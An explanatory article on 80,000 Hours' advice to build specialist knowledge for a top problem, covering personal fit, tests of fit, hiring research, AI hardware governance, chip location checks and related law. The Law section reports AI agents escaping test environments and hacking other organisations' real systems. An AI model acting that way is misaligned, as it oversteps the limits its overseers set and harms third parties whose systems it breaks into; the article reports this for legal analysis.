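# The 80,000 Hours advice to build expertise relevant to a top problem

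## What the profile says and where it came from

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that offers free research and advice to people who want to do good with their careers. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *80,000 Hours*, Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in July 2011. They founded it as part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others most.

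80,000 Hours staff first rank global problems by their importance, tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how few people already do that work), then look for careers relevant to the ones near the top. In June 2026, its site menus listed seven core problems, including AI systems that seek power, engineered pandemics, war between great powers and factory farming.

In September 2023 the organisation began publishing a series of eight profiles, each on a skill set it thought useful for such problems. It added the profile on emerging powers in October and an introduction to the series in December. Seven of the profiles cover broad abilities or experience: policy and politics, organisation-building, research, communicating ideas, software, engineering, and experience with an emerging power such as China. The eighth is about knowing a particular subject well. Its page is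 titled "Specialist knowledge relevant to a top problem", though the site's menus listed it as "Expertise relevant to a top problem".

### From transferable skills to useful ones

The series came out of a change in 80,000 Hours' advice. In its first years the organisation strongly emphasised earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate, and from about 2015 it moved towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy. Its 2017 career guide then told readers to build skills, credentials and connections that are useful almost anywhere, and recommended consulting as a good way to get them. By 2023 the staff had come to doubt this. In *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023), they explained that readers who focus on transferable assets may neglect the experience that the most impactful jobs require. They gave two specialist examples, working in an AI lab and studying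 synthetic biology. The new advice was to "get good at something useful" and keep concrete back-up plans, instead of trusting that general skills will transfer. Transferability still counted in an option's favour, other things being equal.

Both versions of the advice draw on the idea of career capital, which is anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference, or to find a fulfilling job, later on. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide, divides it into five parts. *Skills and knowledge* grow fastest in a job where colleagues push a person to improve and give plenty of feedback. *Connections* are the collaborators, mentors and friends a person meets through work. *Credentials* include formal ones such as a law degree, and anything else that signals ability to an employer, like a writer's blog or a programmer's public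 code. *Character* covers honesty, humility, good judgement and similar traits, which depend a good deal on the people someone spends time with. *Runway* is how long a person could live comfortably with no income. The chapter recommends at least six months of runway, and 12 to 18 months for anyone who may want to make a major career change.

Skills take priority among the five because they make the others easier to get. For example, someone with useful skills can more easily win credentials and meet people. The slogan of the 2023 series is therefore "build useful skills", where "useful" means both that employers value the skill and that work on a pressing problem requires it. A specialist's skill may meet only the second condition, since a narrow field can matter a great deal to one problem and still have few employers.

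When 80,000 Hours announced the complete series, it also gave a practical reason for publishing it. It thought its site had left many readers with too little regard for career capital, and that they were choosing jobs for the good they could do immediately. It considered this a mistake in most cases, especially for young people, because a few jobs do far more good than the rest and career capital is one of the main ways to reach them. Someone who neglects it may therefore give up a lot of impact later for a small gain now. 80,000 Hours added that building career capital and doing good now often conflict less than people suppose, because some of the best training comes from working on an important problem. It applied the argument even to urgent problems, saying that the decision to do a machine learning PhD should not depend much on when a person expects AI to match or exceed people at most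 work (their "AI timelines").

The argument requires that career capital, and not just talent or luck, moves people into the tail. The launch announcement asserted this without data. The career guide gives some evidence, mostly about age and practice. Experts tend to peak between 30 and 60, and expert performance in an established field usually takes 10 to 30 years of focused practice. In the 2026 version of the guide's chapter *How to get good at something useful*, Todd also cites Fatih Guvenen and colleagues, who found that average earnings in the United States more than double between a worker's mid-twenties and the peak at around 50. These figures are strong evidence that people become much better at their work over decades, but weaker evidence about which investments bring the improvement. Todd himself says luck plays a large part, including in his own career.

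The 2026 chapter keeps the five parts but adds a warning against the opposite mistake of piling up generic credentials for years when one could already be doing something worthwhile. Todd's example of an acceptable delay assumes a horizon of only five years. A person who trains for one year and is then 30% more productive for four does as much work as they would have done in 5.2 years without the training. Over the same five years, the training would break even if it made them 25% more productive.

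### The debt to Karnofsky

*My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021), a forum post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had some influence on the form of the series. Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the long-run future. Karnofsky contrasted aiming for a path, meaning a particular role on a particular cause, with building an aptitude, meaning an ability that many roles and causes can use. His examples of aptitudes include running organisations, getting things done in a bureaucracy and explaining ideas to a new audience. For each aptitude, he described how someone might try it and tell whether they were on track.

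Karnofsky preferred aptitudes mainly because people can test them. Whether a job comes up on a given path depends heavily on chance, so a person may never learn if they would have been good at it. In almost any communications job, however, they can find out within two or three years whether they communicate well. He also guessed that impact varies much more between people within one aptitude than between aptitudes. 80,000 Hours said it broadly agreed with the post and that discussions with Karnofsky had partly inspired its focus on skills. Its staff had earlier described his view of career advice as "very different" from their own when introducing a 2021 podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*.

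Several of the eight profiles clearly correspond to one of Karnofsky's aptitudes, but the profile on specialist knowledge does not. The closest aptitude is academia, where he named AI, biology, epidemiology, climate science, economics and philosophy as promising fields, and where he conceded that an aptitude hardly differs from a career path. This difference matters when people change problems. A good manager's skills remain useful after a move from pandemics to AI, but an immunologist who makes the same move leaves most of their expertise behind, and so takes a bigger risk in choosing which problem to work on.

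A closer precursor is 80,000 Hours' *Applying an unusual skill to a needed niche*, an article from November 2021. It argues that a community working on a problem needs a small number of experts in each of the main areas it needs to cover, even obscure ones. During the Ebola crisis, anthropologists turned out to be vital because they understood how burial practices might spread the disease and how to change them. 80,000 Hours concluded only that people who work on biological risks need a few anthropologists among them, not that many readers should study anthropology. It also admitted that it could see no way to connect some subjects to the top problems, in which case retraining may be better.

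### The text of the profile

80,000 Hours' *Specialist knowledge relevant to a top problem* is under 500 words long, including headings and lists of links. Most of it is a list of fields, with a sentence or two of reasons for some of them. It has no example people, ways to predict one's fit or signs of being on track. The organisation-building profile (80,000 Hours, 2023) has all three, and a narration of it lasts more than twenty minutes.

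80,000 Hours makes its firmest case for biology. It says that many of the possible technical measures against pandemics will require expertise in parts of biology, and picks out synthetic biology (the redesign of organisms and their genes), mathematical biology (including models of how infections spread), virology, immunology, pharmacology and vaccinology. The same knowledge can help in a policy career focused on biological risks.

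80,000 Hours recommended building expertise in AI hardware because it expected that expertise to become increasingly important for governing frontier AI systems, the most advanced of their day. It expected this because specialised hardware is a crucial input to developing those systems.

80,000 Hours calls economics valuable in a huge range of roles "when combined with another skill set", and mentions research into which global problems deserve priority, improving decision-making in large institutions, and designing policy. An economist without another skill set would find less encouragement in the profile than the subject's prominence there suggests.

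In a single line of the profile, 80,000 Hours lists history, knowledge of China and law as other areas it sometimes recommends, without giving a reason for any of them. A reader can infer some reasons from elsewhere on the site. In the same series, 80,000 Hours recommends experience with an emerging power, especially China, as a way to improve global coordination. The profile also links to a career review (an assessment of a single career path) on law school in the United States. A separate 80,000 Hours article of advice for people with experience in particular fields has a section on each of the three subjects.

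After the list, 80,000 Hours adds that people will probably need some specialist knowledge whatever skill they build. Somebody in policy has to know the policy area, and a programmer might take up machine learning or information security. The list is there only to point out valuable areas that readers "might not otherwise consider learning about", so it is neither ranked nor complete, and a field's absence from it is no evidence against that field. Few subjects bear more directly on the risks of AI than machine learning, for example, but the list omits it, presumably because the site's readers already know to consider it.

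The profile offers very little on how to begin. 80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference*, the page that introduces the series, says that every skill page goes into detail about how readers can test their personal fit, meaning roughly how well they can expect to do at the work. This profile instead says that the areas are very different and that "it's hard to give any specific advice that applies to all of them". It refers readers to three general articles on graduate school, finding a career that fits and being more successful in any job. It then lists seven career reviews, on subjects as varied as biological risk, AI hardware, data collection for AI alignment, economics PhDs and investigating unexplored global issues.

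The excuse is partly fair, since a summer in a virology lab reveals nothing about a person's aptitude for contract law, and no single test could cover both. But 80,000 Hours could have included a line or two on how to try each field instead of leaving that to the linked pages.

### Authorship and later changes

Benjamin Hilton, a former UK government policy adviser who worked at 80,000 Hours as a research analyst, was most likely the sole author of the profile. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it as Todd (2023), *Specialist knowledge relevant to a top problem*, but the web address of that entry contains the name Hilton. 80,000 Hours includes the profile under September 2023 in its *Author archive* for Hilton. In the *Author archive* for Todd, the entries for that month are the profiles on policy and on organisation-building. The policy profile appears in both archives, so 80,000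 Hours evidently credits both authors when a profile has two.

The profile was still online in October 2025, and in August 2026 it was still listed in Hilton's archive and among the skills on the series page. 80,000 Hours has published little else on the subject. In June 2026 it had four items filed under "Expertise relevant to a top problem", compared with 31 for policy and political skills and 218 for research.

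The series as a whole has meanwhile become harder to find. 80,000 Hours once listed all eight skills in its site menus as the top ones to build early in a career. By June 2026 the menus had no list of skills, and only a link at the foot of the page led to them. The November 2024 version of *The most useful skills for making a difference* still had an entry on engineering, about speeding up the development and use of technology to help solve global problems. By August 2026 the list had seven entries and no longer included engineering.

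One small edit matters more to a person deciding whether to specialise. In 2024 the introduction to the series page recommended choosing between skills "primarily" by personal fit. By August 2026 the word "primarily" was gone, and the introduction told readers to weigh fit together with what is "most likely to be useful in future". 80,000 Hours did not explain the edit on the page, but the 2026 career guide's remarks on how rapidly AI could change the world suggest a motive. Further down, the page still gave the older advice that fit should settle most of the choice, because the skills on the list probably differ little in usefulness and a person's fit for them varies a great deal.

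## How to choose a field and test your fit

The general articles that the profile links to, and their 2026 successors, describe most of a method for choosing a specialism. A reader finds several fields that matter to a pressing problem, chooses among them by personal fit, tests the choice on a small scale, and then commits for a couple of years at a time.

### Personal fit

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, which the organisation stopped updating in 2023, defines personal fit as the ratio of the productivity a person would have in a job over the long term to the average productivity of the other people likely to take that job. Someone with a fit of 2 would be twice as productive as that average. The ratio depends on the comparison group, so a good mathematician might have a fit of 1 among mathematicians but well above 1 among people who model epidemics.

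Fit then acts as a multiplier:

total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

80,000 Hours applies the same multiplication to career capital and illustrates the formula with a choice between two options. A person expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B, where the top 30% produce twice the average. If B's average impact is 1, this person's impact there is 1 × 2 = 2. Their fit in A is 1, so A's average impact has to be more than 2 for A to be the better choice. The comparison may favour B even more, because an employer can replace an average worker more easily than an excellent one.

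Fit deserves this much attention only if people in the same field differ a lot in output. 80,000 Hours quotes a study of expert performance which found that the most prolific 10% of workers in a field make about half of all contributions, and the least productive half make about 15%. On average, then, members of the top tenth produce about five times the field's mean, and members of the bottom half produce about 0.3 times the mean. Some of this difference comes from luck that nobody can choose a field for, as when two equally skilled researchers pick equally promising questions and one turns out to be far easier to solve.

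The ratio also leaves out what other people are doing. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* entry explains that it measures absolute advantage, whereas people who coordinate should look at comparative advantage. Someone who would be a better immunologist than policy adviser may still contribute more as an adviser if their group working on pandemics has plenty of immunologists but nobody else who can deal with a ministry.

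### The fields in 2023 and 2026

The formula needs a figure for average impact, and the lists of recommended fields are a rough substitute. *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of the 2026 career guide, has a new list. Its main tier is five specialist skills, followed by a second tier of fields that 80,000 Hours considers valuable but "less targeted at the most crucial gaps" and in some cases less transferable.

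| Field | 2023 profile | 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware | Highlighted | Main list |
| China and other emerging powers | China "sometimes" recommended | Main list |
| Machine learning | Suggested as an addition to software skills | Main list |
| Information security | Suggested as an addition to software skills | Main list |
| AI governance and strategy | No entry | Main list |
| Economics | Highlighted | Second tier |
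| Synthetic biology | Highlighted | Second tier, with bioengineering |
| Virology, immunology, vaccinology, pharmacology, mathematical biology | Highlighted | No entry |
| History | "Sometimes" recommended | Second tier, certain areas only |
| Law | "Sometimes" recommended | No entry |

The second tier also includes applied mathematics, robotics, engineering (especially for pandemic prevention), international relations, security studies, public policy and some branches of philosophy.

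The columns differ partly because the lists had different purposes. The 2023 list was meant to point out fields that readers might overlook, and 80,000 Hours covered software and emerging powers in separate profiles. Adding machine learning to the main list is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind. The change in biology is clearer. Biology had the first and longest entry in 2023, but three years later only synthetic biology, bioengineering and engineering against pandemics remained, all in the second tier.

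80,000 Hours recommends several of the five main fields in large part because few people have the relevant expertise. It says that many promising ideas in AI safety lack engineers to carry them out, that few people in AI governance have more than a couple of years' experience, that Western decision-makers tend to understand China poorly, and that people working on AI risk know vastly more about software than hardware. For information security, the main worry is that somebody could steal advanced AI systems or new biotechnologies.

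In the chapter, 80,000 Hours mentions law only as one of several subjects that overlap with AI governance, and near the start it warns readers not to train as lawyers without thinking seriously about automation. A law student could reasonably conclude that the degree is more useful as a way into AI governance than as a specialism of its own.

80,000 Hours concedes that the specialist list could look quite different for someone with other views about what matters. A reader who thinks pandemics are more pressing than AI has good reason to prefer the 2023 list, which names the relevant parts of biology individually.

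### Fields outside the lists

The anthropologists who helped during the Ebola crisis worked in a field that appears on neither list. 80,000 Hours looks for both a gap like the one they filled and a chance that the person will excel. Its advice on obscure fields is mainly for people who already have the skill, and it suggests they ask experts in the problem area how the skill might apply.

*Thoughts on doing good through non standard EA career*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses the same example and reaches a more discouraging conclusion. It guesses that an anthropologist would have to do more good than 90% of their profession, and probably more than 99%, to match the median operations staff member at an effective altruist organisation. The essay also looks for evidence against this guess. In a survey by the American Anthropological Association, 12% of respondents with a master's degree in anthropology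 worked in humanitarian aid, health or international development. The essay also cites a paper which reported that an impressive number of local anthropologists had worked on malaria control, although academic medical anthropologists placed little value on such applied research.

The essay's more useful argument is that training in an unusual field makes sense when a group needs something that ordinary members of the profession would not provide. If a group working on pandemics needs an anthropologist, it can usually hire an ordinary one, so nobody needs to spend years becoming an anthropologist for its sake. The author contrasts this with history, where useful research on how social movements grow might need a taste for quantitative, big-picture methods that history PhDs do not especially teach, or a choice of topic that few historians would make. A person who takes this route has to judge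 alone which questions matter, and the author doubted their own judgement was good enough to do this without advice.

Together, the two pieces suggest that a trained anthropologist who cares about pandemics should find out whether a group working on them needs an anthropologist before considering retraining, while a school-leaver with the same concern should probably study something other than anthropology.

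### The ladder of tests

Once a reader has a few candidate fields, the next step is to rank them by a rough guess at fit and write down the uncertainties that would most change the ranking. *How to find the right career for you*, another chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, then recommends a series of tests, ordered from the smallest commitment to the largest. After each test, the reader updates the ranking and decides whether to go on. The chapter recommends starting small because people often do the opposite. Someone who wants to try economics, for instance, will apply for a master's degree when they could have learned a good deal from a textbook or a single course.

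The steps and times below are those of the 2026 guide, with examples for a person considering AI hardware.

| Step | Time | Example for AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Read career reviews and other research, and ask a chatbot what the jobs are like | 2–5 hours | The career review of the field |
| Speak to someone in the area | 2 hours | A chip engineer |
| Speak to a friend for an outside view | 2 hours | A fellow student who has seen them do lab work |
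| Speak to three more people and read one or two books | 20 hours | People in a chip company, a university and a think tank |
| Do a short project, or apply for jobs | 1–4 weeks | An online course on optical chips |
| Take a placement, internship or degree | 2–24 months | An internship at a chip company |

The first four steps take 26 to 29 hours in all, which is less than a working week. For many people the first step will be enough. 80,000 Hours' career review *Expert in AI hardware* says that the field requires strong quantitative and technical skills, that it will not suit most people, and that there is a real possibility of doing harm in it. Under the formula for total impact, if a job's average impact is negative, high personal fit makes the result worse.

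80,000 Hours advises readers to stop investigating when further tests no longer change their best guess, or when the time they set aside for the decision runs out. A commitment as large as medical school may justify months of investigation, while a job that is easy to leave justifies much less. Readers may still feel very unsure at the end, and 80,000 Hours advises them to go ahead with their best guess anyway.

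A graduate student who worked near quantum computing hardware went through much of this process in public. After reading about AI hardware in an 80,000 Hours article, the student spent about 100 hours looking into it and wrote up the results in January 2021 as *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* The post covers four kinds of work for AI hardware experts, from forecasting to policy advice, and possible careers in each.

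The student ended the investigation with further tests to run and three plans, without concluding that AI hardware was the right field. The tests were an online course in photonics (the use of light to carry or process information), a summer internship in AI hardware, a reading group on technology policy, and an application for a fellowship that places scientists in government. Plan A was to stay in technical research and do occasional stints in government, perhaps after five years in industry. Plan B was to move entirely into government and policy if combining the two proved impossible. The fallback, plan Z, was to take a job in quantum computing at a company or national laboratory, then reconsider how to have an impact from there.

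The replies show why the ladder puts conversations so early. One of them reopened a question that the student's 100 hours of mostly solitary work had seemed to settle. The student's first impression from reading was that the effective altruism community already had enough expertise in hardware forecasting, so one more specialist would add little. A commenter who worked on such forecasts disagreed. The best public forecast, for example, relied on the sale price of chips and left out the cost of power, data centres and networking. The commenter also found it hard to get time with hardware experts, and said most of them knew about something very specific and near-term.

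The student planned to treat the fellowship application as a significant test of aptitude for policy, even if it ended in rejection. That would give too much weight to one selection committee's decision, since employers' methods of choosing people are not very accurate.

### Mastering a field

Passing these tests shows only that a field is worth entering. For advice on becoming an expert in it, the profile refers readers to a section of 80,000 Hours' *All the evidence-based advice we found on how to be more successful*, which lists four requirements: some talent for the subject, mentors who know how to teach it, between five and 30 years of focused practice, and luck. Researchers disagree about how much talent matters compared with practice. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, the best-known researcher on the subject, attributed expertise almost entirely to practice. 80,000 Hours takes the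 middle position that both matter.

80,000 Hours draws on Ericsson's account of focused practice, in which a learner needs specific goals aimed at their weaknesses, rapid feedback, intense concentration and a good teacher. Most drivers have none of these, so they don't become experts even after thousands of hours of driving.

80,000 Hours advises committing to a field in stages, because nobody can sensibly commit to one for 30 years at the outset. People first try many options in small ways, then narrow them down by how likely they are to succeed, how much they enjoy the work and how valuable the skill is. Signs of promise include rapid improvement, favourable assessments from experts, lasting motivation, and objective markers such as a place on a top PhD programme. They then commit for a couple of years, reassess, and make a larger commitment only if those years went well. This approach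 suits some fields better than others. Two years in AI governance could include a lot of real work, whereas an immunology PhD student may still be learning the techniques after two years.

The article also suggests choosing a new and neglected field as a shortcut to expertise. Practice counts most in old, predictable domains such as running, and people reach the forefront sooner in newer ones. 80,000 Hours gives the example of GiveWell, whose staff, in its view, became experts on charity evaluation in about five years despite having little background in it. Its 2026 guide makes the same argument for AI governance. However, 80,000 Hours does not discuss a drawback of this shortcut. A new field has few experienced mentors and no settled standard of good work, so a beginner reaches the forefront quickly but gets less of the teaching and feedback that the article calls essential.

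### How well anyone can predict fit

All of this assumes that people can tell, at least roughly, where they will do well. The best evidence comes from psychologists who study hiring. They give candidates or employees a test or interview, measure how well the same people do the job, and calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

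In the older article on personal fit, 80,000 Hours put the correlation for the best predictors at about 0.5 to 0.65. Its source was a 2016 paper by Frank Schmidt and colleagues, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, which updated a famous 1998 meta-analysis by Schmidt and John Hunter. The table in the 2026 guide has lower figures. Structured interviews, in which the interviewer rates answers against traits chosen in advance, come first at 0.42. Tests of job knowledge follow at 0.40, biographical data at 0.38 and samples of work at 0.33. Unstructured interviews, which 80,000 Hours considers closest to going with one's gut, have a correlation of 0.19. Years of experience come last at 0.07.

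These figures come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. They argued that psychologists, themselves included, had for decades adjusted their results upwards too much. If a company hires only people with high test scores, their scores cover a narrow range and the test looks less useful than it would be across all applicants, so researchers raise the correlation to compensate. The adjustment is large, at 67%, when a company hires the top half of applicants on the test itself. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the company had chosen by some other method. The proper adjustment for those studies is usually below 10%, yet researchers had applied the large one to them as well. Sackett and colleagues left out adjustments they could not justify, and most of the leading estimates fell by 0.10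 to 0.20. Other specialists have disputed that choice, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

Even the older figures mean that prediction is weak. The share of the variation in performance that a predictor explains is the square of its correlation, so 0.65 explains 42% and 0.42 explains only 18%. Suppose that a person's score on the best predictor places them in the top 30% of candidates. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 gives them about a 48% chance of ending up in the top 30% of performers, compared with 30% for someone chosen at random. If the top 30% produce twice the average, the rest must produce about 0.57 times the average. This person's expected fit is then roughly 0.48 × 2 + 0.52 × 0.57, or about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.65, it would be about 1.4. So in the example of the two options, option A would need to be only about a third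 more impactful, rather than twice as impactful, to be the better choice.

People's performance in a field may well vary as much as 80,000 Hours says, but they can predict only a small part of that variation before they start. This qualifies the advice to put fit first. Predicted fit can decide between two fields of similar importance, but it rarely justifies choosing a field that matters several times less.

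A person choosing a specialism may find it harder to predict their performance than an employer would. According to 80,000 Hours, the studies cover performance over only the next couple of years, and longer forecasts are probably less accurate. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the best predictors tend to be specific to the job, and that some of them do not work for beginners. For example, a test of virology skills is not useful for someone who has never studied virology. This is a reason to try the short course or project on the ladder, which provides at least some relevant work to judge. But the studies cover people who had applied for or already held the job, so they were likely to suit it. Differences in fit may be easier to see for someone comparing very different fields.

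Several weak signals are also better than one. When Sackett and colleagues averaged over all possible combinations of up to five common predictors, the mean correlation was 0.47. In the 2026 chapter, 80,000 Hours similarly tells readers to collect at least five expert opinions of their chances and average them. It also recommends asking people in the field which traits drive success, getting as close as possible to the real work, and applying for many jobs to see who makes an offer. It names structured interviews and biographical data as the two most predictive methods, but its own table ranks job knowledge tests above biographical data. The slip matters for specialists because they set out to acquire knowledge, which, unlike general intelligence, improves with study.

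The figure of 0.07 for experience measures years spent in a relevant field, not focused practice, so it does not contradict the advice to practise for decades. It also compares people who mostly have the basic training already, so it gives no reason to think that an untrained person could do an immunologist's job. Evidence on focused practice is mixed. 80,000 Hours cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues, in which practice explained about 20% of the variation in performance in fields such as sport, chess and music but only 1% in the professions, though other researchers dispute the size of the effect. A would-be specialist should not count on years alone to make up for a poor start, and at the two-year review should check how fast they are improving and what they have produced.

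## What specialists do in AI safety and governance

AI hardware is the best documented of the fields in the profile. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* career review as a contractor in 2023. According to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*, the review builds on his work in the institute's compute governance team. Compute governance means steering AI development through the chips and data centres it needs, so Grunewald was recommending the field he worked in.

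### Why chips offer a means of governance

Progress in AI depends mainly on ideas, data and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. People can easily copy ideas and data and send them anywhere. Chips are much easier to control, for several reasons given by 80,000 Hours. Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, which do this work tens to thousands of times more efficiently than general-purpose processors. A regulator can count the chips and add up their performance. They also draw a lot of power, and a company training a frontier model has to keep them close together so that data can pass between them quickly. Few firms can make these chips. The machines that print the finest circuits cost about $150 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them.

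The least secure of these premises is that compute is necessary. Grunewald thought it would very likely remain vital for at least five years, until 2028 or later. He also acknowledged that a sudden improvement in algorithms could let developers train powerful models with relatively little compute, in which case a rule aimed at large clusters of chips would miss them.

### The work and the people who do it

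Most of the jobs Grunewald describes are in research. Forecasters, for example, estimate how long it takes for the computing power a dollar buys to double, and use the result to predict what AI systems will be able to do. Others map the supply chain for chips, design schemes for monitoring large training runs, or investigate whether a mechanism built into a chip could help enforce a rule. Engineers can build prototypes of such mechanisms. Any of them may also write briefs for officials or answer their questions. Some hardware experts do this part-time while working in industry.

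The research group Epoch AI published a good example of this work in November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. It estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. When power is the limit, a site's capacity is roughly

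capacity = (power supply ÷ power per chip) × performance per chip

China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the leading American designer, and its best chips do less computing for the same energy. For an official deciding on export controls, the estimate is evidence that China is short of chips more than electricity.

In mid-2023, very few people were doing such work out of concern about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Grunewald estimated that the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time workers were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 were working on other compute governance projects. He asked some people in the field, counted those he knew of and allowed for uncertainty in the upper bound. He excluded support staff and anyone with a different motive, such as an official who enforces export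 controls for ordinary security reasons.

Researchers told Grunewald that the need for hardware expertise was strong, but it was unclear whether the need would last five years, or whether the field could use many more experts or only a few. Some aspects of hardware had no expert among the people working on existential risk, so one person who understood one of these aspects could add a great deal. A newcomer should therefore find out which aspects lack experts before choosing a speciality.

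80,000 Hours' advice on hardware careers depends on a person's experience. People who already have hardware expertise can apply for policy fellowships and research posts, and some can move directly into senior roles. Washington think tanks such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) employ them. Graduates with a relevant degree but no professional experience should usually work in industry first, ideally at a company like Nvidia. For people with neither, Grunewald was unsure that hardware was the right choice unless they were especially keen on it or likely to excel. They would typically need a degree in computer engineering and perhaps a master's, and it takes some years of studying or working with hardware to gain the expertise most in demand.

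Grunewald also warned that the work can do harm. Denying some countries or companies access to compute might increase international tension or concentrate power among those who still have access. A scheme for monitoring how companies use chips could invade privacy, and bad actors could exploit it. Engineers who make chips cheaper or better may speed up the progress that worries them. People who go into industry for the experience may also find it hard to give up the salary. He suggested that they save more than usual, give away earnings above a fixed threshold, and stay in a community that helps them keep to their values.

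### Chip location checks

Since 2023, mechanisms for locating AI chips have gone from a research topic to a political issue. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some of them there. Regulators would be more likely to notice the smuggling if they could verify where the chips were.

The most promising method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most about 200 km away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Beijing therefore cannot appear to be in Singapore unless someone extracts its key or otherwise defeats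 its security.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that software-only location verification seemed feasible and relatively cheap. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, was more cautious. It compared several methods by whether a regulator could verify the result, how accurate and secure they were, and how easily they could be repeated. It favoured timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and argued that such a system would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its serious shortcomings had received too little attention.

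One limit of location verification is its precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from a Malaysian data centre just across the strait, and it could not identify a building.

Other difficulties are administrative. A chip may change hands several times, so CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be. To avoid conflicts of interest, it also recommends having a certified third party run the servers. Companies would choose their own methods at first. After a period of testing, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, could require the best methods.

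Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and one of the main supporters of location checks in Congress, is a specialist who worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips. He told Reuters that the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent technical experts agreed. Eight lawmakers from both parties then introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, Reuters reported in May 2025.

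The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A legislator with no background in hardware would have found it much harder to question the association's claim.

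The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had just signalled support for adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. This requirement is looser than the one CSET favours.

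Nvidia had meanwhile acted on its own. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Even a perfect location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in another country. The Commerce Department addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that an overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China. If the points are those used in earlier export rules, an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly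 760 of them. Hardware specialists can work out whether that is enough to train a dangerous model, and how a company might divide its orders to stay below the limit.

### Law

One urgent question for lawyers in 2026 was whether the EU's AI Act applied to tests of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

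Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market or puts it into service, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Commission could point out that the models broke into real systems. The companies could answer that the definition describes deliberate field trials, not laboratory tests that went wrong. The exclusion might also cover some incidents and not others, since it no longer applies once a model is on the market.

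A second dispute was about whether AI companies may cooperate on safety. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release models more slowly looks like a limit on output, which courts usually treat harshly.

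Good intentions may not be much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. But subscribers who sue also have to show that the competitors had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to support such a claim. Sharing the results of safety tests is easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because it need not restrict what anyone sells.

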